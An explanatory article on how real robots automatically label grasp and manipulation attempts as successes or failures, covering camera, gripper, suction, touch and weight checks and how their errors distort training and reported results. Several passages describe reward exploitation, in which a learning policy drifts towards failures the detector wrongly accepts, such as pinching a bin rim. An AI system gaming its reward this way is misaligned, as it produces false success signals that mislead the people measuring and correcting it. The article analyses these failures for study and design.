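# How real robots detect their own success, and how that detection fails

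## Why a learning robot needs an automatic success check

Robotic manipulation means using a robot arm to move objects, for example to pick parts out of a bin, plug in a cable or fold a shirt. Engineers can program these movements by hand or train the robot to copy human demonstrations. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task many times and an algorithm adjusts its policy towards behaviour that earned a higher score. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Each attempt, from the starting position to the recorded outcome, is called an episode. The score is called the reward, and on real robots it is usually 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one.

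In a simulator, a program can check for success by reading the exact position of every object. On physical hardware, the designers have to build a success detector, which is any automatic check that labels an episode a success or a failure. It can be anything from a threshold on finger position to a neural network that grades photographs. The detector's output alone defines the task for the learning algorithm.

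### One grasp, from first image to stored label

In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), a Google project on picking objects out of bins, each grasp attempt is an episode of at most 20 steps. At each step, a camera over the robot's shoulder photographs the bin, and the software records whether the gripper is open or closed and how high it is above the bin floor. The policy uses the picture and these readings to choose an action, which can shift or rotate the gripper, open or close the fingers, or end the episode. The robot then carries out the action. In a good episode, the gripper comes down over an object, the fingers close, the arm lifts, and the policy ends the episode.

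To measure the result, the robot then moves its arm out of view and the camera photographs the bin. The gripper opens over the bin, and the camera takes a second photograph. The software compares the two with an image subtraction test. If enough pixels differ, something fell, so the gripper must have been holding it. The software stores the images, the actions and the resulting reward. Dropping the object also returns it to the bin for the next attempt.

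Other robots check the hand and not the scene. A gripper-closure check infers a held object from fingers that stopped before closing fully.

Both checks can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a failed episode that the detector labels a success. For example, the fingers stop on the loose edge of a toy, the check passes, and the toy drops a moment later. A false reject is a successful episode that the detector labels a failure. QT-Opt's image test could make this error with small objects, because dropping one changes few pixels.

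How much damage either error does depends on the base rate, the share of episodes that truly succeed. The base rate changes with the policy. QT-Opt's hand-written starting routine grasped something 15 to 30% of the time, and its final policy did so 96% of the time. The base rate also varies between tasks on the same robots. In the test data for QT-Opt's successor, *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021), 46% of episodes were successes for lifting any object, but only 2% were for lifting the toy milk. At a base rate of 2%, if a detector accepts every success and wrongly accepts 2 of every 98 failures, half of the episodes it labels 1 are failures.

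Even if these errors are rare at first, they can become common during training, because the policy gets the same reward for a false accept as for a real success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that when the detector is a trained image classifier, the policy can learn to reach situations unlike anything in the classifier's training data, where the classifier wrongly outputs "success". This is exploitation, meaning that training has shifted the policy's behaviour towards failures that the detector accepts. In a hypothetical grasping example, the policy learns to pinch the rim of the bin because the rim stops the fingers as well as an object does. If the robot pinched the rim just as often on its first day as on its last, the detector would have a false-accept problem, but the policy would not have learned to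 exploit it. Distinguishing the two requires records from before and after training.

### Three things called "success"

The designers want the gripper to hold the object securely, but the sensor tests something narrower, such as whether the fingers stopped before they closed completely. The software stores the result as a 1 or a 0.

A toy octopus from the QT-Opt test set shows how an accurate sensor reading can still produce a wrong success label. The robot would lift the soft toy by one tentacle, the camera image looked like a good grasp, and the policy ended the episode. As the arm kept rising, the octopus slipped out and fell back into the bin. The image test ran after the slip, so the software correctly stored a 0. If the robot had instead checked whether the gripper had closed at the moment the policy ended the episode, and the tentacle was thick enough to keep the fingers apart, the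 software would have stored a 1. The sensor would have been right that the fingers had not closed, but the software would have been wrong to infer that the object was secure, and nobody reading the 1 later could see the error. Kalashnikov and colleagues remarked that ending episodes at a greater height would have given more robust feedback, so the timing of the check matters as well as what it measures.

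An early version of the same project ended episodes using a scripted rule meant to detect that the gripper was holding an object. The rule checked only whether the gripper was open or closed, its height, and whether the next commanded movement was upwards. As written, an empty gripper that had closed and risen would meet all three conditions. This flaw mattered little because the rule decided only when to stop, and the reward still depended on the image test.

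Designers can also make the stored number differ from the sensor's result on purpose. In the version where the policy chose when to stop, an episode got a 1 only if the image test was positive and the gripper was above a set height at the end. If the robot gripped an object but barely raised it, the episode would pass the image test but still get a 0.

People who judge a robot's success still need a definition of it. In *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), human operators graded 3,718 real-robot episodes as successful, suboptimal (the robot reached the goal with a poor-quality finish) or failed. Using a reward of 1 or 0 would require deciding whether suboptimal episodes count as successes.

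### Why people cannot label everything

Still, a person could judge most of these cases at a glance. Singh and colleagues observed that users often find it easier to say whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that can. But they thought learning algorithms need too many episodes for anyone to label each one by hand.

The MT-Opt fleet, seven arms set up to run day and night, gives a sense of the volume. An episode took about 25 seconds including the reset, which comes to roughly 3,300 episodes a day per robot and 23,000 for the fleet. Assume that a person needs five seconds to look at the final images, decide and press a key (an assumption for the sake of the estimate, not a measurement). Then

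23,000 episodes × 5 seconds = 115,000 seconds ≈ 32 hours

of labelling for each day of robot time. That is four people on full eight-hour shifts, weekends included, doing nothing else. The fleet did not keep up that pace all year: the project collected nearly 800,000 episodes over 16 months, about 35 days' worth at the full rate. Labelling all of them would still take some 1,100 hours.

Human labels can also arrive too late. QT-Opt's robots ran unattended at night and on weekends, and in the last phase of training they loaded an updated policy every ten minutes. Labels that arrived the next morning would have missed most of those updates.

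One person can label episodes for more robots when the episodes are long. At five seconds per label, one labeller could keep pace with five robots running 25-second episodes, or with about thirty robots packing a phone, its charger and its manual into a box, which takes two to three minutes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a project in which operators labelled every episode from 96 robots, and the success rate on phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The whole fleet stopped from noon to one o'clock while the operators had lunch, losing 96 robot-hours, compared with 8.3 robot-hours lost to hardware and software faults in the rest of the run. Automatic labels alone would not have prevented the lunchtime stop, since the operators also reset the scenes and watched for safety.

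### One label, two uses

During training, the success labels are the reward. Afterwards, researchers count labels again to report how often the policy succeeds. If the same detector produces the labels for both, one fault can corrupt both the training and the reported success rate. For example, if a detector mistakes a pinched bin rim for a grasped object, training makes rim-pinching more common. The reported success rate then rises as if the robot were learning to grasp, because the detector counts every pinch as a success.

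QT-Opt used the same image test to supply the reward and to score the final policy, so an error in the test could affect both. The team reviewed 28 grasps that the test had marked as failures and found that 3 were successes. If those 28 are all the failures among the 714 test grasps (seven robots, 102 attempts each), which fits the reported 96%, the correction raises the success rate only from 96.1% to 96.5%. But the review covered only grasps marked as failures, so it could not find false accepts (failed grasps marked as successes), which are the errors that training tends to multiply.

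Labels made to score policies can later become training data. In *Rollout then Recycle*, operators labeled episodes to compare seven policies on 12 tasks, and the project then released the episodes as a dataset. Any quirk in how an operator judged a "clean" finish carries over to any model trained on the data.

### From grasping projects to general policies

Between about 2015 and 2021, the large real-robot projects mostly taught grasping because, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot can check for itself whether it is holding something. One early project in that survey made more than 800,000 grasp attempts on up to 14 robots. Washing a cup has no such simple check and no simple reset, according to a different survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026).

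*AutoDex* (2026) describes a system that automatically grasps objects with a multi-finger hand, labels each grasp and resets for the next, using 100 different objects. The system relies on physical trials because geometric models can be used to rule out collisions and unreachable poses, but not to confirm that the fingers will keep hold of the object.

Since 2025, many projects have used a vision-language-action model as the starting policy for training. This is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It can already perform many tasks to some degree, and practice on hardware makes it reliable at one of them. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) refined such a model, built by the company Physical Intelligence, on laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. Each episode got one success label, which determined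 the whole reward. Every step before the last received −1, and the last step received 0 after a success or a large penalty after a failure. The algorithm learns to predict the total reward still to come, so one wrong label shifts the training target at every moment of an episode that can last minutes. Human raters judged the episodes on several quality measures to produce the published success rates.

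Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, returned to automatic labels for training. They refined π0.5, an earlier model from the same company, on four fast tasks, including picking a block off a rotating plate. With at most ten minutes of robot data per task, average success rose from 42% to 97%. For the block task, the detector registers a success when the hand is above a set height and the gripper has stayed closed past a midway threshold for five consecutive steps, which take a sixth of a second at the robot's control rate.

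Taken literally, that rule would also record a success if the gripper closed on nothing and then rose, so the detector's labels alone could not establish that the robot was lifting blocks. The reported success rates do not depend on the rule, because a human observer verified success separately in the final trials and found that the refined policy picked up the block in 30 out of 30. It probably helped that the policy was already picking up the block in 19 of 30 trials before reinforcement learning began, so real successes were common from the start.

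## Checking the hand: finger position, force, suction and touch

Dong and colleagues' rule for the block task could count an attempt as a success even if the gripper had closed on nothing. Checking how far the gripper closed would catch this error, and requires only the position reading that most electric grippers already produce.

### Finger position

*DISF* (2025), a paper on planning grasps from an object's shape, describes a simple check of finger position. A two-finger gripper closes on an object and the arm lifts it. The software then commands the gripper to close again, waits one second and reads the distance between the fingers. If the distance is more than 3 mm, the software records a success. The project used this check to score its planners, but the same rule could supply a reward.

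The lift and the second closing command each prevent one kind of false accept. The lift moves the fingers away from the rim of the bin, so they can't be resting on it. If the object slips out during the lift, the fingers may stay where they had stopped until the second command closes them the rest of the way. The team chose finger position over force because force sensors drift and give noisy readings.

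The threshold causes false rejects. A bank card is less than 1 mm thick and a thin cloth squashes to about the same thickness, so a robot holding either would get a 0. Levine and colleagues, in an early Google grasping project, also remarked that closure checks miss thin objects. Lowering the threshold helps only if the gripper reliably reads close to zero when empty, and some grippers don't. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) describes a competition robot that ran the same close-again check on one of its grippers. Its other gripper, a 3D-printed one for small parts, was too flexible and loosely fitted for the team to measure its opening precisely. For that gripper, the robot held each part up in front of a red table tennis racket, and a wrist camera checked the colour at the gripper tip.

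Checking only the width can produce false accepts because it doesn't measure other things, such as which object the robot is holding and how. In simulation, *DISF* counted a grasp as a success only if the lifted object ended up within 6 cm of its intended position and within 30 degrees of its intended orientation. On the real robot, the object's pose could not be measured that accurately, so *DISF* used the 3 mm rule. A wine glass that rotated 90 degrees in the fingers would fail the simulated test but pass the real one. The new planner succeeded on all five test objects in both settings, and *DISF* treats the matching rates as evidence that the grasps transfer to hardware. The grasps may well transfer, but the hardware test was easier to pass.

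Kiyokawa, Nagata and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Grasping Arbitrary Objects On-the-Move*, used a closure check for training. Their robot picks up objects while driving past them at 10 to 20 cm per second. After each attempt, the software records a success if the gripper has not fully closed. The label G, which is 1 or 0, enters the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = grasp loss + G × speed loss

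The robot learns where to grasp from the grasp loss and how to correct its driving speed from the speed loss. The speed loss is multiplied by the success label G, so the robot learns about speed only from attempts labeled successful. If the check labels a failed grasp a success, the robot learns both a bad grasp and a bad speed correction. The team did most of the training in simulation and used real objects only for fine-tuning, so the project is weak evidence about how the check performs on hardware.

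### Joint readings from a whole hand

A hand with several jointed fingers gives many position readings, compared with one from a two-finger gripper, and a trained model can replace the threshold. In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch* (2025), a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that outputs a probability) labelled most of 1,500 grasps from how far each fingertip had moved. People supplied the first labels. The team kept refitting the model as data came in and corrected some labels by hand after looking at the images.

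A larger project from the same laboratory measured how well this kind of label works. In *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability*, Nakahara, Buvailik and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,000 grasps of 200 objects with a four-fingered hand with 16 motorised joints. The robot lifted each object 10 cm and held it for three seconds. A camera system recorded a success if the object had risen by at least 5 cm. When the camera could not find the object, often because the hand hid it, the label came from a model based on fingertip displacement. This model used the gap between the commanded and actual joint positions, which is large when an object blocks the fingers.

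People then checked the images taken after each lift and stored a corrected label for every grasp. The automatic labels matched theirs 92.34% of the time. The automatic system had labeled 415 of 5,288 failures (7.8%) as successes and 351 of 4,712 successes (7.4%) as failures.

In follow-up work on the same recordings, the team trained a new detector and tested it on objects that were not in its training data. Using joint readings alone, its labels matched the human labels 97.75% of the time. Adding touch and sound from the fingertips raised this to 98.60%, and adding the outside camera raised it to 99.14%. So joint readings alone gave better labels than the original system, which relied mainly on the camera.

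This is the strongest evidence on real hardware that a hand's own sensors can detect whether it is holding something. However, the robot chose its finger positions at random, and about half of the grasps succeeded. A policy in training would produce a different and changing mix of grasps. Nakahara and colleagues also warn that their original displacement model is specific to one hand and one set of objects.

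### Grip force

A gripper can also measure how hard its fingers are pressing. If there is an object between them, it pushes back. *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2015) used this signal in one of the first large grasping datasets. A two-armed Baxter robot chose a random point and angle on a cluttered table, closed its gripper there and raised it by 20 cm. The software then used the gripper's force readings to label the attempt. Over about 700 robot hours, the project collected 50,567 attempts and labelled 6,266 of them successes. It labelled 8% of random grasps successes, compared with 38% of grasps chosen with help from a network trained on earlier attempts.

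The gripper opened to 75 mm but closed only to 37 mm, so it could squeeze only objects between those widths. If the fingers close around a pen 12 mm thick, 25 mm of free space remains and the pen stays on the table. The force sensor registers no force, and the software correctly stores a 0. But the attempt failed because of the gripper, and the network has only the image and the grasp angle to learn from. It will learn that pens are impossible to grasp, which is false for any hand that closes completely.

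A finger-position check on the same gripper would need its own threshold. The reading is 37 mm both when the hand is empty and when a pen lies loose between the fingers. With the 3 mm rule from the *DISF* project, every attempt on this robot would count as a success.

Thin objects measurably affected the data. Pinto and Gupta compared their network with a few hand-written rules for predicting grasp success. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, the rules were right 53.4% of the time. Adding a rule that the gripper could not grasp objects narrower than its minimum opening raised this to 59.9%. The network reached 79.5%.

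Force readings can also produce wrong labels. If a mug hangs from one finger by its handle, the robot has lifted it without squeezing it, and the label will be a false reject. A soft toy may push back too weakly to reach the threshold. Force readings can also make an empty gripper look full. Some grippers estimate force from motor effort, so fingers pressing against their own mechanical stop can appear to be gripping an object unless the software also checks their position.

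The main advantage of checking the gripper's own readings is speed. For *Generating Future Observations to Estimate Grasp Success in Cluttered Environments*, Gomes, Mou and colleagues (2024) collected 24,364 grasps of plastic objects in 96 hours, or one every 14 seconds, using the gripper's feedback to label them. A network given an image from just before the fingers closed predicted the label correctly 89.7% of the time. The remaining 10% includes both wrong predictions and wrong labels, and we can't tell from the accuracy figure how many there are of each.

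### Suction pressure

Many warehouse robots pick things up with suction cups. A pump draws air out through the cup, and the surrounding air pushes the object against it. Team O2AS detected whether its suction tool was holding an object by measuring the air pressure in the tube. While the cup is open, air flows in and the pressure stays near that of the room. When an object covers the cup, the pressure falls, and if it falls far enough, the software records a success. The check requires no extra movement, and the robot can keep reading the sensor while it carries the object.

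The signal is very steady with an easy object. *Compliant Suction Gripper with Seamless Deployment and Retraction for Robust Picking* (2022) reports 1,000 picks of a thin, 5-gram plate. In every cycle, the pressure inside the gripper fell to 91 kilopascals (kPa) below room pressure, about nine-tenths of a perfect vacuum. The maximum pressure in the cup varied by no more than 4.34%.

Leaks make the threshold harder to set. The holding force is the pressure difference multiplied by the area of the cup. For a hypothetical round cup 30 mm across, with an area of 0.000707 square metres,

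91,000 Pa × 0.000707 m² ≈ 64 newtons, enough to hold about 6.5 kg

20,000 Pa × 0.000707 m² ≈ 14 newtons, enough to hold about 1.4 kg

A cup that leaks badly and reaches only 20 kPa can therefore still carry a 200-gram net bag, but software with a 50 kPa threshold will label that pick a failure. The same cup could seal perfectly on a 10 kg box and pass the threshold, yet fail to lift the box. Reading the pressure again after the attempted lift catches this false accept, because the seal breaks when the cup pulls away.

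*Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking* (2020) sorted 51 failed suction grasps by cause. Uneven surfaces were the most common cause, and porous objects accounted for 10 failures. Other grasps failed because the cup landed on an edge or the object was too heavy. If a porous object prevents any seal, the pressure sensor correctly labels the grasp a failure. Porosity causes label errors only when a partial seal still lifts the object. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017) describes an alternative, a gripper with infrared sensors inside the suction cup. These should detect an object even if the seal leaks, but they might also respond to an object that the cup is only touching.

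A pressure reading also can't show how many objects the robot has lifted. If a second envelope clings to the first, the cup seals just as well. A gripper with several cups can lift two neighbouring packages at once, with a good seal at every cup. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) separates these multi-pick failures from holding failures, in which the robot drops the package or never gets hold of it.

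Their paper describes Amazon robots that use eight suction cups to move packages from a conveyor belt onto mobile robots. The fleet handled up to 5 million packages a day and more than 200 million during the evaluation, with a success rate of 98%. A pick counted as a failure if the package did not reach the mobile robot, so a package dropped on the way was a failure even if the cups had sealed at first.

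The 98% is the share of picks that succeeded and does not measure how often the labels were wrong. When successes are this common, false rejects do the most damage. If the system wrongly rejected 1% of good picks, about a third of the recorded failures would actually be successes.

A correct failure label can still mislead a model trained on it. Li and colleagues found that a sizeable share of the failures had causes their model had no information about, such as worn suction cups. A model given only the package and the chosen pick will learn to associate them with failures that the cup caused. The team suggested using the model's mistakes to monitor the robots' health.

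*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Amazon project that trained a model on about 275,000 labelled picks of individual products. Successes outnumbered failures by about 11 to 1, so the team gave failures extra weight in training. This stops the model from ignoring failures, but it gives the same extra weight to every false reject. Wang and colleagues also point out that a bad pick can damage a book or open a box of smaller items. A pressure check could pass both picks, since the cup may keep its seal throughout.

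### Touch

A touch sensor can show the shape of the contact as well as its strength. GelSight, one of the best-known designs, is a soft gel pad with a reflective coating. Coloured lights shine on the coating, and a small camera behind the gel photographs how it deforms.

Calandra, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *The Feeling of Success*, put a GelSight sensor on each finger of a two-finger gripper and collected 9,269 grasps of 106 objects. The robot closed its fingers with a random amount of force, lifted the object and waited two seconds to give a loose object time to slip. A neural network trained to detect contact then labelled each grasp from the GelSight images. People labelled a few borderline cases by hand and corrected the rare labels that looked wrong. An object still slipping slowly after two seconds would get a false accept.

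The best-known numbers from this project come from a second set of networks, which predicted the outcome before the lift, so they do not measure the accuracy of these labels. Predictions from touch and vision together matched the label 77.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for vision alone. Always guessing the more common outcome would have matched about 62% of the time.

Taking the labels and the inputs from the same sensor can unfairly favour touch in the comparison with vision. If a gel pad has a permanent dent that looks like contact, the labelling network may record successes when the hand is empty. The same dent appears in the predicting network's input before the lift, so that network can learn to associate it with success. Its measured accuracy then rises because the test labels contain the same error. A network that uses only the outside camera gets no such benefit, because the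 dent does not appear in its images.

This probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of touch in the project. Calandra and colleagues also used the networks to choose grasps on 12 new objects, and the robot succeeded 94% of the time with touch and vision, against 80% with vision alone. With vision alone, the robot sometimes tried to lift when one finger was not touching the object, which never happened with touch. The inputs also give some protection, because the network received the difference between the gel images from before and during the grasp, which cancels marks that look the same in both.

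Gel pads wear out, and a new pad does not look exactly like the old one. In this project, one sensor's gel tore and slipped more often than the other's, so the team replaced it more often. Predictions from that sensor alone were 73.8% accurate, compared with 75.3% for the other. The team suggested that the replacements might be the reason, but the standard errors were 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

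James, Church and colleagues (2019), in *Tactile Model O*, replaced the labelling network with a fixed rule. Their three-fingered hand has soft fingertips with small pins on the inside, and a camera in each fingertip photographs the pins. Before every grasp, the software stores a reference image of each untouched fingertip. At the top of the lift, it compares the new images with the references using a measure called structural similarity:

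$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2ab + k}{a^2 + b^2 + k} \times \frac{2C + m}{V + W + m}$$

The software computes this score for matching 7-by-7-pixel patches of the two images. Here a and b are the average brightnesses of the two patches, V and W are their variances, C is their covariance, and k and m are small constants that keep the division stable. The first fraction falls when the patches differ in brightness, and the second falls when they differ in pattern or contrast. Identical patches score 1. The software averages the score over the whole image, and a fingertip counts as deformed if the average is below 0.96. If at least two of the three fingertips are deformed, the grasp gets a success label.

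Taking a new reference before each grasp limits the effect of slow sensor changes on the label. Such changes do occur in this hand. A network trained to recognise objects by touch was 93% accurate on the original data but only 77% accurate in later live tests, and the team thought this was partly because cables, springs and cameras had shifted. The labelling rule would still reject an object wedged between one fingertip and the palm, and accept an empty hand whose fingertips were pressing on each other. The team reported that false labels were "minimal" in testing but gave no numbers.

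They did publish a confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong answers, for a network that predicted the outcome before the lift:

| Label from the touch check after the lift | Predicted failure | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (373) | 304 | 69 |
| Success (1,483) | 23 | 1,460 |

The network was right 95% of the time, but it predicted success for 18% of the failures (69 cases) and predicted failure for only 2% of the successes. James and colleagues call the 69 cases false negatives, but in the terms used for success detectors they are false accepts. The cases are not fully independent, because the team cut ten overlapping image sequences from each of 520 grasps. In a separate test with varying grip force, the mistakes clustered around the force at which the grasp was barely strong enough.

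These numbers and the results in *TacPrint* (2026) show why a robot should check for contact after the lift. *TacPrint* tested a fingertip sensor in 40 trials for each control method. The robot succeeded in 15 trials when it closed and lifted as soon as it detected contact, and in 35 when it first used a detailed map of the contact to shift its hand. If contact before the lift had counted as success, the first method would have produced 25 false accepts.

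A more demanding test is to disturb the object while the robot is holding it. *The Role of Tactile Sensing for Learning Reach and Grasp* (Zhang, Andrussow and colleagues, 2025) does this in simulation. After each grasp, the arm lifts the object while random forces push on it. The main reward is 1,000 times the fraction of the test that both fingers stay in contact, so a grasp that fails halfway gets about half the full reward. Grasps that a standard planning method had marked as robust passed only about 15% of the time. On a real robot, the same test would take extra time and drop more objects, and the touch sensor would have errors that simulated contact does not.

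### When holding the object is not enough

Many tasks need more than a secure hold. *DA-GRD* (2026) describes a robot that uses touch to correct a grasp when its picture of the object is out of date. In 60 real trials with six objects, including a hammer and a computer mouse, the robot lifted the object 43 times but held it the way the task required only 23 times. A perfect detector of held objects would have labeled all 43 lifts as successes, and nearly half of those labels would have been wrong for the task.

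Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures*, used a simulator to study how many such errors leave a trace in the robot's joint data. A two-armed robot passed a cube from one hand to the other in the first task and inserted a peg into a socket in the second. For each task, Bedi kept 500 episodes that a simple check based on joint data had marked as successes. The simulator's exact object positions showed that 238 of the cube episodes and 159 of the peg episodes had failed.

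Bedi then trained two detectors to find these false accepts. One used the speeds of the 12 arm joints, and the other used the position and size of the object in the final camera image. In the cube task, the joint-speed detector caught 97% of the false accepts and the image detector caught 99%. In the peg task, the joint-speed detector caught only 65%, compared with 94% for the image detector. The joint-speed detector also flagged 19% of the successful peg insertions as failures, while the image detector flagged 1%.

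The difference fits the physics of the two tasks. Dropping the cube lightens the arm's load and changes how it moves, while a peg that stops just outside the socket may hardly affect the arm. Nakahara and colleagues got good labels from joint readings on real hardware because they asked only whether the hand held something, and a held object blocks the fingers.

Bedi treats the joint figures as upper bounds. The simulated sensors had no noise, and in the cube task some of the differences that revealed the failures were about one part in a thousand, which noise in a real sensor would hide. In the peg task, the scripted controller knew where the peg was and adjusted the arm's path to it, so the joint readings contained information that might be missing under a learned policy. The image figures are probably optimistic too, since the detector found the object by its colour in a clean, computer-generated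 picture.

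## Checking the scene: before-and-after images and scales

In Bedi's simulated peg task, a camera image showed many failures that barely affected the arm's joints. A camera or scale can also check a real grasp from outside the hand by measuring what has left the bin or what falls back into it. This works with any gripper, even one with no sensors.

### Photographing the bin before and after a drop

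As in the QT-Opt example, the image subtraction test compares photographs of the bin taken before and after the gripper opens over it, with the arm out of view both times. The software counts the pixels whose brightness changed by more than a small amount. It stores a 1 if the count is above a threshold and a 0 otherwise.

In symbols, let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$ in the first and second photographs. A simple form of the rule is

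$$N = \text{number of pixels with } |B_i - A_i| > d, \qquad \text{label} = 1 \text{ if } N > T, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here d is the smallest change in brightness that counts, and T is the threshold on the number of changed pixels.

Between the two photographs of the drop test, only the released object and anything it lands on should move. Comparing photographs from before and after the grasp attempt would make the drop unnecessary, but a gripper that reaches into a pile shifts objects, and so changes pixels, even when it picks up nothing.

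Because of this timing, the test also checks how firmly the gripper holds the object. If the object slips out before the first photograph, both photographs show it in the bin and the label is 0. This happened with the toy octopus that accounted for many of the failed grasps in the QT-Opt tests. If the object slips out after the first photograph and lands in the bin, the label is 1, because the photographs differ as they would after a deliberate release. The label is 0 if the object falls on the floor or sticks to the fingers instead of dropping. If it sticks, the next attempt starts with the object still in the gripper.

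### Choosing the threshold

Suppose each pixel in a photograph of a 400 by 300 mm bin covers one square millimetre, and camera noise changes about 50 pixels between any two photographs. A tennis ball 67 mm across covers about 3,500 pixels, and a button 15 mm across covers about 180. With a threshold of 300 changed pixels, dropping the ball into the bin gives a 1, but dropping the button gives a false reject. With a threshold of 100, which is still above the noise, both give a 1.

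The lower threshold makes false accepts more likely. If the gripper is empty but a tennis ball in the bin rolls 2 cm between the photographs, about 2,600 pixels change, far more than when the button is dropped, so no pixel-count threshold can accept the button and reject the rolling ball. The robot has to wait until everything in the bin is still before taking the first photograph.

If the sun comes out between the photographs and brightens the whole bin by more than d, all 120,000 pixels count as changed. The software can scale both photographs to the same average brightness, but this won't remove a shadow that covers half the bin. Raising d also helps, but a grey object dropped into a grey bin may then go undetected. Taking the photographs a few seconds apart limits the effect of slow changes such as sunset.

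### Two checks on 14 robots

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues combined the drop test with a gripper-closure check. Their team at Google collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, with 6 to 14 robots running at a time. People only swapped the objects in the bins and switched on the system.

The software recorded a success if the gripper's position reading was above 1 cm. This check often missed thin objects, so the team added the drop test. Passing either check was evidently enough for a success label.

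Accepting either result reduces false rejects but adds false accepts. Assume that each check misses 10% of successes and accepts 1% of failures, and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 attempts with 200 real successes, the possible rules give these errors:

| Rule | False rejects | False accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 20 | 8 |
| Success if either check is positive | 2 | 16 |
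| Success only if both are positive | 38 | about 0 |

On real robots, the two checks' errors are not fully independent. The finger reading can miss a sticky note because it is thin, but the photographs can still show it because it is wide. Both checks may miss a small, thin object such as a screw. Such cases were probably rare in this project because the objects were between 4 and 20 cm long.

The robots' cameras also sat at slightly different angles, their lighting varied, and their fingers wore down unevenly. The camera and lighting differences matter little for the drop test, because the software compares two photographs from the same robot. Finger wear could matter more for the closure check, since it may change the reading of an empty gripper. A threshold of 1 cm leaves more room for such differences than the 3 mm used in *DISF*, but it misses more thin objects.

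Levine and colleagues used the labels to train a network to predict whether a movement would end in a successful grasp, and retrained it four times as data came in. The success rate during collection rose from 10–20% to about 70%. In a test on new objects, the trained system failed in 20% of attempts, compared with 69% for random movements. The team did not report how often the labels were wrong, but an improvement this large would be hard to explain if most of them were wrong.

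### QT-Opt's reward

QT-Opt kept the drop test and left out the closure check. Its seven robots trained on about 1,000 objects. Each robot had four to ten objects in front of it at a time, and staff changed the objects every four hours during the working day. The project collected 580,000 grasp attempts over four months.

The image test decided whether an episode earned the final reward of 1. To encourage quick grasps, the team also subtracted 0.05 for every step before the last. In an episode of ten steps, the rewards therefore add up to

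success: 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.55

failure: 0 − 9 × 0.05 = −0.45

A wrong label changes the total by a full point, equal to 20 steps of penalties. In one comparison on the real robots, the penalty raised the success rate from 53% to 63%.

Kalashnikov and colleagues found that a policy trained only on the stored attempts succeeded 87% of the time on new objects. About 28,000 further attempts, made by the policy during training, raised this to 96%, even though the image test sometimes marked successful attempts as failures.

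The project's figures don't show how long the test took. The paper reports about 800 robot hours in total, which works out to five seconds per attempt. That seems too short for as many as 20 steps, two photographs and a drop. If each of the seven robots instead ran for 800 hours, an attempt took about 35 seconds, closer to the 25 seconds in the later MT-Opt project.

Once the episode ends, a fixed program moves the arm, opens the gripper and triggers the camera. The policy can't block the camera or choose when to take the photographs. It can still affect the result through what it leaves in the gripper and how it leaves the objects in the bin, so the design limits exploitation but doesn't rule it out. Dong and colleagues' rule for picking a block off a rotating plate gives less protection, because it measures only the height of the hand and the closing of the gripper, and the policy controls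 both.

### Which object did the robot pick up?

The pixel count is much the same for a dropped red cup and a dropped blue one. If the task is to fetch the red cup, picking up the blue one would be a false accept. Jang, Devin and colleagues (2018), in *Grasp2Vec*, compared photographs in a way that identifies the object. A neural network converts each photograph of the bin into a list of numbers describing its contents, and a second network does the same for a photograph of the object in the gripper. Training pushes the networks towards the relation

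bin before the grasp − bin after the grasp ≈ object in the gripper

The numbers depend mainly on which objects are present, not where they lie, so this comparison can use photographs from before and after the grasp itself. On real images, the difference between the two bin photographs matched the right object 89% of the time for objects in the training data and 88% for new ones.

The method still needs a separate check for a held object. Jang and colleagues assumed that the robot could already tell whether it had grasped something, for example because the gripper had not closed fully, and they trained the networks only on grasps labelled successful. If the check accepted a failed grasp, the networks would learn from a photograph of an empty gripper as if it showed an object taken from the scene.

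### Weighing the bin or the hand

A load cell is a piece of metal that bends very slightly under weight. Sensors glued to the metal change their electrical resistance as it bends, and electronics convert the change into grams. With load cells under the bin, the software subtracts the reading after the lift from the reading before the attempt to get the weight that left the bin. With a load cell in the robot's wrist, the software subtracts the known weight of the empty gripper from the reading after the lift.

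The arm must not touch the bin during the second reading. If the gripper is pulling up on the rim, the scale shows a lower weight, as if an object had been removed. If the arm is pressing down on the bin, the extra force hides the drop in weight when an object really has been removed. A wrist sensor avoids this problem once the arm is clear of the bin, but it also responds to the arm's own movement, so the arm has to stop before the reading is reliable. If a gripper weighing 1 kg accelerates upwards at 0.5 metres per second squared, the sensor registers an extra 0.5 newtons, equivalent to about 50 grams.

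A tangled object, such as a wire harness still hooked to its neighbours, pulls on the robot's wrist with more than its own weight. *A Closed-Loop Bin Picking System for Entangled Wire Harnesses* (2023) describes a robot that uses force signals alongside its camera for such cases, and cites an earlier system that used a force sensor to judge whether each pick succeeded.

If a scale under a bin reads in steps of 5 grams, rounding can shift each reading by up to 2.5 grams, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 5 grams. The bin may still be shaking if the robot takes the second reading right after the lift. If the vibration adds an error of up to 6 grams, the total error can reach 11 grams.

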